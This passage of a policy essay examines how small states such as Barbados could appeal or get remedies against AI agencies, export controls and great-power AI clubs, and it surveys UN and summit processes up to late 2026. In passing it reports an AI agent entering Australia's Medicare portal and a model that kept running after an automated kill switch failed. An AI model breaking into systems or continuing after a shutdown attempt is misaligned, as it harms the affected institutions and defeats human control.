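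### The Marshall Islands and Vanuatu

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014 the islands' government sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to pursue disarmament. The Court can decide a case only if both sides accept its jurisdiction. Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted it in advance for most disputes, and the other six did not agree to take part.

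In October 2016 the Court dismissed the three remaining cases without considering disarmament. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued, because the three states could not have known that the Marshall Islands opposed their conduct. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. A few months later, Britain changed its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction to exclude cases about nuclear disarmament unless the four other nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consented.

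An AI treaty could avoid this problem by requiring every member to accept the Court's jurisdiction when it joins. Barbados could then sue the United States or China there for breaking the treaty, but it could not sue the AI agency, because only states can be parties to the Court's lawsuits.

Vanuatu obtained an opinion from the International Court of Justice without needing any opponent's consent. The UN General Assembly can request an advisory opinion by a vote in which no state has a veto. In 2019 law students at the University of the South Pacific proposed requesting one on climate change. Vanuatu's government adopted the idea and gathered more than 130 co-sponsors, and the Assembly approved the request by consensus in March 2023. In July 2025 the Court advised unanimously that states must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating companies, and that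 a state that fails in this duty may owe compensation.

A similar request could concern whether a state must stop its companies' AI agents from breaking into computers abroad. The Court's opinion would not bind anyone, but smaller states could rely on it in negotiations and in national courts. A treaty can make such opinions binding. Under the 1946 convention on the UN's immunities, the UN and a member state that disagree about the convention must accept the Court's advisory opinion as decisive. An AI treaty could include the same clause and require the agency to request an opinion whenever a member asked for one.

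### Yassin Kadi's frozen assets

In October 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people it associated with al-Qaeda. The European Union then froze his assets in Europe, as the UN required. Nobody gave him a hearing or showed him the evidence. In September 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to him. The judges said they were reviewing only the European regulation, but their ruling meant the EU could not carry out a UN sanction against someone without giving him reasons and a chance to answer.

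The court left the freeze in place for three months so that officials could correct their procedure. They sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and renewed the freeze. He won again in 2010, and in July 2013 the highest court confirmed that the officials had not substantiated any of the allegations. By then the UN had removed him from its list.

The judgments also put pressure on the Security Council, because sanctions that Europe would not enforce were easier to evade. In December 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson's office to examine requests from people who wanted to be removed from the sanctions list, and the first ombudsperson took up the post in 2010. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the case to the Council. This reverses the usual advantage of a veto holder, at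 least until a case is referred, because a member that opposes removal has to act to keep the sanction in place.

The ombudsperson covers only the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list, hears people and organisations but not states, and sees secret evidence only if governments choose to share it. Smaller states also can't count on their own courts' judgments having the same effect as those of European courts. But a court in a country that supplies essential equipment could have a lot of influence. If the agency imposed an AI sanction without explaining it, and Dutch judges refused to let their government withhold ASML's machines on that basis, the agency would have to explain the sanction.

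### Villagers, patients and immunity

An international body can harm individuals as well as states. The World Bank set up its Inspection Panel in 1993, after long protests over a dam on India's Narmada River. Two or more people can complain to the panel that a Bank project is likely to harm them because the Bank broke its own rules, even if their government supports the project. A similar right to complain would help Barbadian patients if their government had agreed to a suspension in exchange for aid.

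The panel's members can never work for the Bank after their term, so they have little reason to please its managers. Their first case, in 1994, was about a dam in Nepal, and the Bank dropped the project the following year. But the panel only reports to the Bank's board, and it can't order compensation. In 2000, after it criticised a plan to resettle farmers on land used by Tibetans and Mongolians, China withdrew its request for a loan and said it would pay for the project itself.

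Cholera victims in Haiti could not get a hearing for their claims against the UN. Peacekeepers from Nepal brought cholera to the country in October 2010, when sewage from their base reached a river that people drank from. The epidemic killed about 10,000 people. The UN's agreement with Haiti had promised a commission to hear claims, but the UN never set it up. In 2013 the UN refused claims on behalf of 5,000 victims, saying the claims would require a review of "political and policy matters". Victims sued in New York, but a court held that the UN was immune, and an appeals court agreed in August 2016. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised that December and proposed a plan worth about $400 million, but governments contributed only a small fraction of that.

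An AI agency would probably have the same immunity, and with good reason, since without it any member's courts could put pressure on the agency. But the treaty would then need to set up a claims body from the start, with judges and funding. Otherwise the agency could decide after an accident whether anyone could hold it responsible.

| Mechanism | Standing | Information | Independent reviewer | Suspension | Remedy |
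|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO dispute panels | Any member state | Good | Yes, but appeals stopped in 2019 | No | Retaliation, of little use to small states |
| Lawsuit at the International Court | States, if the other side has consented | Good | Yes | The Court can order it | Binding, if the Court hears the case |
| Advisory opinion | Through a UN body | Good | Yes | No | Not binding, unless a treaty makes it so |
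| EU courts on sanctions | The person affected | Fairly good after 2008 | Yes | Rarely | Ends the measure within the EU |
| UN ombudsperson | People and groups on one list | Depends on governments | Mostly | No | Fairly strong since 2011 |
| World Bank Inspection Panel | Two or more affected people | Good access to Bank files | Mostly | No | A report to the board |
| UN claims process in Haiti | None in practice | Poor | None | No | None |

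No mechanism does well on all five features, and suspension is the rarest of them. Kadi spent eleven years on the UN sanctions list before being removed.

### Appealing a refused chip licence

Suppose the country whose health ministry wants 500 chips has joined an AI agency that licenses chip exports. An American intelligence service tells the agency in confidence that the ministry will let a Chinese company use the cluster, and the agency refuses the licence. The treaty provides for an appeal on this timetable:

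- **Day 0:** The agency refuses the licence and sends the ministry a summary of the accusation.
- **Day 7:** The ministry appeals. The agency gives its whole file to three judges and to an advocate with a security clearance, who acts for the ministry.
- **Day 10:** The judges decide what the ministry may have in the meantime.
- **Day 30:** The judges hear both sides, partly in secret.
- **Day 45:** They rule and publish as much of their reasoning as they safely can.

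All the member states elect the judges by majority for a single nine-year term, so judges have no re-election to seek. Each judge stays until a successor takes over, which prevents a great power from emptying the court by blocking appointments. No judge from the ministry's country or the United States sits on this case. Since legal costs could deter a poor country, the agency pays for the advocate. A partial precedent is the advisory centre in Geneva that has given developing countries cheap legal help in WTO disputes since 2001.

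The summary can omit how the Americans got their information, but it must include the company's name and what the ministry has supposedly agreed to. The European Court of Human Rights set a similar minimum in 2009, when it ruled that Britain had to tell terrorism suspects enough about the allegations for them to instruct their advocates. The ministry replies that the company services its scanners and has no access to the cluster. The advocate has read the secret evidence, an intercepted message about "remote access to the ministry's machines", and argues that it refers to the scanners.

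Having someone argue the other side is important. The American court that approves intelligence surveillance normally heard only the government, and it refused just 11 of almost 34,000 requests between 1979 and 2012, though it made the government change others. Even so, once the advocate has read the message, she can't ask the ministry about it without revealing what it says.

American officials might refuse to show the judges the message. In Kadi's last case, the European judges said they would decide on the material they had if officials withheld evidence. An AI agency's judges should do the same. Intelligence services would probably share fewer warnings as a result, and some of the warnings they withheld would be true. But the agency could still inspect the cluster more often in response to a warning it couldn't prove, and for 500 chips that should usually be enough.

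Judges also need help with technical claims. Suppose the refusal relies on a report by American engineers who say that the ministry could hide an outside user from the inspectors. The people best able to check that claim are employed by chipmakers, AI companies or the American government. The judges should therefore have their own experts from universities and testing institutes in several countries. These experts should declare their recent employers and accept limits on their next jobs. If only an American laboratory has the right equipment, one of them should choose the tests and watch them being run.

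Even independent experts may know less than the engineers who designed the chips. So the side that controls the information should have to prove its claim, and should lose on that claim if it refuses to let anyone check it. This applies Buchanan and Keohane's used-car reasoning to a single case.

Suspending the refusal would be risky because the chips would then be shipped, and the agency might not get them back. The judges could instead order the agency to lend the ministry the same computing power in a monitored data centre. At around $2.50 per chip per hour, a typical price in 2025, 500 chips would cost about $1 million from day 10 to day 45. If patients' records are not allowed to leave the country, the judges could release a small batch of chips, perhaps 16, for the most urgent work.

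If the ministry wins, the licence takes effect immediately, without a council vote. Washington might still forbid the manufacturer to ship the chips. The ministry's country could hardly force the United States to lift the ban through trade sanctions, so the agency should supply the chips from its own reserve and suspend the American vote until the United States replaces them. The chips would cost about $16 million at the 2025 price, which an agency with a budget like the IAEA's could afford. The ministry should lose if the intercepted message clearly shows a secret deal with the company.

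The judges could correct a misapplied licensing rule, but the rule itself may be unfair. A rule might count any Chinese contractor as a danger, including one that repairs scanners. Buchanan and Keohane would want the ministry's country to be able to contest such a rule too. The treaty could let any ten members refer a rule to the International Court for a binding opinion on whether it serves the treaty's stated purposes.

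### Would appeals delay urgent safety measures?

One objection is that an AI agency may have to act within hours. If criminals learned to use a hospital's AI model to break into other hospitals' computer systems, it would be reckless to leave the model running during 45 days of legal argument.

The agency's director could suspend the model at once, but the suspension would lapse after 14 days unless the judges confirmed it. Similarly, when an American federal court issues an emergency order without hearing the other side, the order normally expires within 14 days, though a judge can extend it once for good cause. A 14-day limit would have required the Commerce Department to justify its order of 12 June 2026 by 26 June, several days before it withdrew the controls. The Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* stresses that foreign institutions had no warning and no chance to appeal.

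In the first two weeks, the judges should need only reasonable grounds for suspecting a serious danger to confirm a suspension for another month. Any extension beyond that should require stronger evidence. A second order on the same grounds should need the judges' approval in advance, so that a director cannot issue a new one every 14 days.

Two weeks without the model could still harm patients if the director was wrong, so hospitals would need an older model or trained staff as a backup. Judges might also let a justified suspension lapse because the evidence was incomplete. That risk seems acceptable for a hospital model, since the director could return with new evidence, but less acceptable for a training run that might produce a system nobody could control. An order to stop such a run should remain in force during the appeal, and the developer should have to show that continuing is safe.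 The agency could compensate the developer for the delay if the order turned out to be wrong.

### Mottley's condition of sale

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, supports a simpler remedy than an appeal, a "kill switch" that would let her government cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. When an interviewer asked her about it at a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, she said it had to be "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). She also agreed that a frontier developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank.

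The switch is a form of self-help. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant 2004) notes that states traditionally had to assert their own rights when someone broke a treaty. Under Mottley's proposal, Barbados would not have to prove anything to a judge or wait for a ruling. It also would not gain power over anyone else's hospitals, so the switch would not create the mutual threat of the two gunslingers.

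Cutting off a model should also be technically feasible. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, the simplest kill switch disconnects a user from the data centre, while stopping a model on local machines is harder. Barbados should control the connection itself rather than rely on the company's kill switch. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes an incident in September in which an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

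A government can already unplug its own computers, so the main benefits of a switch covering them would be contractual. Barbados could leave without paying a penalty, recover its data, and require the company to say which other products contain the model. A switch that also covered private banks and newspapers would be more dangerous, because a government could use it against its critics. The banks and newspapers would need a right to challenge it in Barbadian courts.

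But the switch only lets Barbados reject a model that it no longer trusts. It doesn't help if a company, the US government or an AI council takes away a model that the hospitals need. It also would not have stopped the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, because Australia had not bought that agent. Barbados's threat to stop buying is also weak because its market is so small. It would have more influence if it bought jointly with its neighbours, as the smaller states of the eastern Caribbean have done with medicines since the 1980s.

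A contract could protect the hospitals somewhat better if it required notice before the supplier suspended their access. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) advises lawyers to reconsider the clauses on suspension, export controls and events beyond a party's control. However, few American companies would promise to supply a model after their government had forbidden it. Under a contract, Barbados could get money back, or perhaps an older model to run itself, but only a treaty could give it a way to contest the American government's order.

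Mottley's demand for compensation is closer to an appeal, because someone has to decide who caused the damage and how much to pay. If the bank had bought the agent, the contract could send the dispute to arbitration, and courts in most countries, including the United States, would generally enforce the award. If nobody in Barbados had bought the agent, a better model is the 1972 convention on damage by space objects, which makes a state that launches a satellite liable for damage on the ground even if the state was not at fault and a private company owns the satellite. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981.

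## Have UN processes given smaller states more say than clubs since 2023?

Since 2023, governments have discussed AI both in UN processes open to every state and in clubs whose members choose who else may join. The UN processes have given smaller states far more seats and a real part in drafting. Clubs have had more effect on AI companies, though only a modest one, and most smaller states had no part in it. It matters which governments do the drafting because a country such as Barbados will get a right of appeal against an AI agency only if governments write one into a treaty.

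### Seven states in everything, 118 in nothing

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed an advisory body on AI. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body counted how many countries had taken part in seven initiatives outside the UN:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries
- the AI principles of the G20
- the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention
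- a declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI
- a statement by G7 ministers
- the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul

The body counted a country as taking part in an initiative if it had endorsed the text or, for the convention, joined the drafting. EU membership alone did not count, and the body left out purely regional initiatives. Seven countries had taken part in every initiative: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. Another 118 had taken part in none, including 48 of Africa's 54 states and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, among them Barbados.

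No more than seven countries could have taken part in everything, because only the G7's seven members could join a G7 statement. The count of 118 absent countries is more useful, but it doesn't measure how much influence the participants had. A country that signed a finished declaration counted the same as the country that wrote it, so the other 68 countries may have had very little influence.

### From Hiroshima to New Delhi

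The G7 launched its Hiroshima process in May 2023 and by October had agreed on eleven principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. In 2025 about twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, published reports on how they applied the code. Around fifty countries have joined a "Friends Group" that supports the process, but they joined after the G7 had written the principles.

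Britain chose the guests for the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The 28 countries that signed its declaration included the United States, China, Brazil and Nigeria, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *28 Countries Sign Bletchley Declaration on Responsible Development of AI*. No Caribbean state signed. On the second day, ten countries and the EU, but not China, agreed with leading developers that governments should help to test models before release.

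The same ten countries and the EU formed the leaders' group at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They agreed to link their publicly funded testing institutes, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. A wider group of 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement. The signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* include Kenya, Rwanda and the Philippines, but not China.

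Sixteen companies promised at Seoul to set risk thresholds beyond which they would not release a model. At least twelve companies have since published safety policies, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs. Each company writes its own thresholds and can change them. The summits probably had a modest effect by encouraging slower companies to follow the leaders.

Later summits were larger, but their declarations were less demanding. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. In February 2026 more than 80 countries, this time including the United States, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that contained only voluntary measures. Before the United States signed, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told delegates that "we totally reject global governance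 of AI," according to Common Dreams' *Bucking 'Huge Consensus' at India Summit, Trump Admin Opposes Global AI Guardrails* (2026).

The declarations became weaker as more countries took part, but the change of American government in January 2025 may also have weakened them. A summit of 28 countries might have achieved just as little after that.

### Pax Silica and China's AI organisation

The United States and China have each started their own club. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing infrastructure. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain joined at the start, and India followed in February 2026. These countries have technology, money or a large market to offer. Barbados has little of these, so it has little reason to expect an invitation.

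China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026 with 29 members and headquarters in Shanghai. According to The Indian Express' *Don't wait for consensus on AI governance*, any interested country may join. WAICO is to set standards and match countries that need AI with suppliers. A small state can join WAICO more easily than Pax Silica, but, as with Intelsat, open membership doesn't guarantee a share of control.

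A smaller state could gain from having both clubs, as Egypt once did from having two possible lenders for its dam. But if each club adopted its own technical standards, a hospital that had bought Chinese models might find it expensive to switch to American ones.

### What the UN built

At first the great powers competed for support in the General Assembly. The United States sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, and in July China sponsored one on helping poorer countries develop AI. Both passed without a vote.

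Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations for the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that the Assembly adopted in September 2024. In it, governments promised to create a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks that settled the details in August 2025. Zambia and Costa Rica thus had a larger part in drafting than either had in the G7 process or at Bletchley. But governments limited both bodies to non-military AI, and the panel may not tell states what to do.

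Guterres proposed 40 experts for the panel, with no more than two from any country. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States had only one vote in the Assembly, but its opposition would probably have blocked such a proposal in a club that needed its support.

The panel can't force a company to share data or stop a training run. Its preliminary report found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, mostly voluntary and concentrated at company level, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). The panel has since examined an incident involving AI agents and described loss of human control as a concern for collective security, according to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’*. Examining incidents this way could help a government with no testers of its own, because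 it would no longer have to rely on the developer's account.

The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica. That can't be literally true, because every UN member could take part in the Assembly's negotiations in 2024 and 2025. He may have meant international meetings devoted to AI. Even so, the figure suggests that the dialogue reached most of the countries that the advisory body had found in none of the seven initiatives.

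The newcomers mainly gained a chance to be heard. The Geneva meeting produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a regulator. Costa Rica suggested that countries agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable categories of risk and a common way to report incidents. Chatham House thinks this is achievable, but concludes that the process cannot bind the United States or China, or compete with Pax Silica and WAICO.

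A common format for reports would be of some use to Barbados. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems in Singapore, Barbadian officials could use the report to check their own systems for the same weakness, but only if someone sent it to them.

### The Call for Control

At the General Assembly in September 2026, national leaders disagreed about the purpose of international AI rules. Mottley, speaking for Barbados, said AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape." *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) also quotes South Africa's demand for an African role in setting the rules and Türkiye's demand for a UN convention. Nigeria refused to surrender its technological future to "paranoia", and Argentina's president argued against regulating in advance. Smaller states would not take a single position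 in a universal process, because they want different things.

On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which asks UN members to explore an international institution for AI. Reports of how many signed it differ because they count different things. The list published by the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. According to The Indian Express, 28 countries had endorsed it by about the start of October. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports a total of 32 states and the Commission by 20 November.

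The first signatories included Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Moldova, so the Call was never just a European project, but none were from Latin America or the Caribbean. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were also missing at the launch. Governments that came later could endorse the text but not change it.

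India had not signed by early October. It takes part in both clubs and UN processes, having joined Pax Silica in February and sent a minister to Geneva in July, as IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the Assembly that each nation has a right to develop its own models, which suggests India worries that control of frontier models could later limit its own. A defence and technology adviser argues in The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* that India should join any open framework but make its support for oversight depend on fair access to compute and models. India is large enough to bargain this way alone, but Barbados would need to bargain alongside other states.

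### Washington and Beijing at the UN, and with each other

Two days after the launch, the Security Council held a debate on AI at which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke. Kratsios said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", according to the news agency dpa-AFX. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony", and said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

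Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, took a position between them. Its foreign minister said that his government took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but that "[p]acing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." His concern is close to the central worry about an AI club. A state can want the leading developers to slow down and still object if those developers, or their governments, then decide who may use the AI that already exists.

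The next day Donald Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington. The White House announced afterwards that the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and would create a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

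The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, described the talks more generally, saying that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, 2026). The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

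A channel between the United States and China that stops a computer failure from becoming a war would help everyone, and it gives neither government new power over Barbados. But smaller states have no access to it. If an American company's AI agent broke into computers in both Beijing and Bridgetown, Washington would have an agreed way to warn the Chinese government but not the Barbadian one.

China advocates for UN processes in New York while it negotiates alone with the United States. These positions can be consistent, because only the two governments can settle how they would warn each other, and a hotline shared by 193 governments would hardly work. China also gives up little by supporting UN processes that cannot bind it. We would learn more from its reaction if the General Assembly proposed inspections of Chinese data centres. The same is true of the United States, which has already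 said it would refuse inspections of its own.

If the two governments ever agree on limits for frontier AI, they will probably do so first in this dialogue. Other states would then see the terms after the hardest bargaining was over, much as fifty states did with the UN veto at San Francisco in 1945.

### The Paris Call and Bridgetown

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 people, mostly by video, to discuss AI safety. They included Bessent, executives of seven companies and leaders from eight other countries, among them Britain, Japan, Norway and Sierra Leone. The meeting ended with the Paris Call. According to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, six states signed it that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. By 20 November, 17 states and 10 developers had signed. On 23 November Macron put the total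 at 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders.

Unlike the Norwegian and Finnish initiative, the Paris Call contains promises from companies. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers agreed to publish known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate their models, and build in ways to interrupt them. Governments agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. A Barbadian bank would benefit from that if an American AI agent hacked it. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gives no timetable or penalties.

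Two weeks later Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome and kept military AI off the agenda. Guterres and Mottley called on UN members to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, covering tests, safeguards and independent evaluation. Guterres also urged governments to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that countries could use the framework to build their own systems, and that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation.

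Three years after Bletchley, a country that had taken part in none of the seven early initiatives was co-writing an international text on AI safety. Participants also raised subjects that had little place at Bletchley. They discussed models that perform badly in Caribbean creoles and proposed pools of AI chips that several countries in a region could share.

But nobody has yet agreed to pay. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that Guterres wants initial pledges of about $3 billion for a fund to build AI capacity, and that the summit's declaration names no donors. The newspaper also found no evidence of a commitment from the United States or China. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

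| Process | States involved | Who led the drafting | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima process | 7, later about 50 supporters | The G7 | About 20 organisations report on their practices |
| Bletchley and Seoul | 28, then 27, plus the EU | The hosts and a core group | Voluntary testing and company safety policies |
| New Delhi | More than 80 | India | No clear change in conduct |
| Pax Silica | Partners of the United States | The United States | Too early to judge |
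| WAICO | 29 founders | China | Too early to judge |
| UN panel and dialogue | Open to all 193 | Costa Rica and Spain | Reports and proposals |
| Call for Control | 20, then 32, plus the Commission | Norway and Finland | No clear change in conduct |
| US–China dialogue | 2 | Both governments | An agreed incident channel |
| Paris Call | 6, then 18 | France | Company promises, still untested |
| Bridgetown summit | Open question who will join | Barbados and the UN | A call to begin talks |

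### Do clubs act while the UN talks?

Defenders of clubs can point to the right-hand column. Companies gave British testers early access to their models after Bletchley, and several adopted safety policies after Seoul. No developer is yet known to have changed its conduct because of the UN panel or the Geneva dialogue.

This argument is fair, but there is little evidence for it. The companies acted voluntarily and often did what they had already planned. Even Britain, which hosted the first summit, temporarily lost some of its access in September 2026 at the White House's request. The UN bodies have also had much less time, since the panel's members took their seats only in February 2026.

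Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, thinks governments are concentrating on the wrong problem. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a world agreement would take years, while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, with large fines and prison sentences for executives. That would probably change companies' behaviour faster than any summit and make Barbados safer, but Barbados would then depend on prosecutors in Brussels and Washington who have no duty to listen to it.

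### Do club rules harden before others arrive?

The opposite worry is that early decisions are hard to undo. Once companies have built their tests around a club's definitions and officials have spent years learning them, a newcomer that wants different definitions has to persuade everyone to redo that work.

The ten countries that agreed on testing at Bletchley, together with the EU, decided at Seoul to link their institutes. The resulting network now works on how to measure and evaluate advanced AI, and the signatories of the Paris Call agreed to draw on its work for their common framework. A country that joined the Paris Call in November 2026 therefore started from methods that a small group had been developing since 2024. Few of those methods would have tested whether a model gives safe medical advice in Bajan, the creole spoken in Barbados.

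Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the Paris Call's principles. Such a rule would put real pressure on developers. It would also require companies everywhere, including a small Barbadian company that wanted to sell software in France, to accept a text that six states signed on its first day.

The worry is weaker for political declarations. The summits' focus moved from catastrophic risks at Bletchley to access and development at New Delhi, partly because India and other hosts wanted it to. Technical standards, tests and supply arrangements are harder to change than declarations, so smaller states should spend more of their limited diplomatic time on them.

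Smaller states have very little capacity to use their formal say in UN processes. In 2027 the UN dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May, Switzerland will host a summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June, and Britain will put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency. A small foreign ministry cannot prepare properly for all of these. It may also lack anyone who can test a model. Global Issues cites a World Bank figure of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. A delegation that has to take other people's evidence on trust gains much less from equal formal terms.

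### Can a club become a universal body?

Clubs have often eventually admitted most of the world. Twenty-three governments negotiated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, has 166 members. But later applicants had to accept the existing rules and usually make extra concessions. China negotiated for 15 years before it joined in 2001, on stricter terms than existing members had.

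Rules for cyberspace followed the same pattern. A small UN group of experts first met in 2004, and in 2015 its successor agreed on 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking critical infrastructure. In 2018 the General Assembly created a second group open to every member. Both groups reaffirmed the same 11 norms in 2021, according to The Indian Express. Opening the process let every member speak and probably made the norms more widely accepted, but the newcomers mostly endorsed what a few states had already written.

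A club can therefore admit new members much more easily than it can renegotiate its rules, so the best time to open it is before it has many rules. The Paris Call is already further along in making rules than the Call for Control, because the Paris Call's signatories have started on a common method of evaluation. The Norwegian and Finnish initiative has left nearly everything about its institution undecided, so its supporters could bring the question to the General Assembly now, with two smaller states leading the talks as Costa Rica did for the panel. If they settle the voting rules among 32 governments first, the other 161 will probably only be able to join or stay out.

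An institution without the United States and China would supervise very few frontier developers, so the Indian adviser concludes that middle powers should build one that both countries can join later. This could reverse the usual order, with smaller states among the founders and the great powers having to accept existing rules when they join.

It is optimistic to expect the United States and China to join an AI agency on its founders' terms. China accepted hard terms from the World Trade Organization because it badly wanted access to other countries' markets. Neither Washington nor Beijing needs anything comparable from an AI agency today, and each could demand a veto as a condition of joining. The founders would have more to bargain with if enough of them, including the EU and India, allowed frontier models into their markets only from developers that followed the agency's rules. A small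 state could add very little to that threat, but if it had helped write the rules, it would have a vote on whether to give them up.
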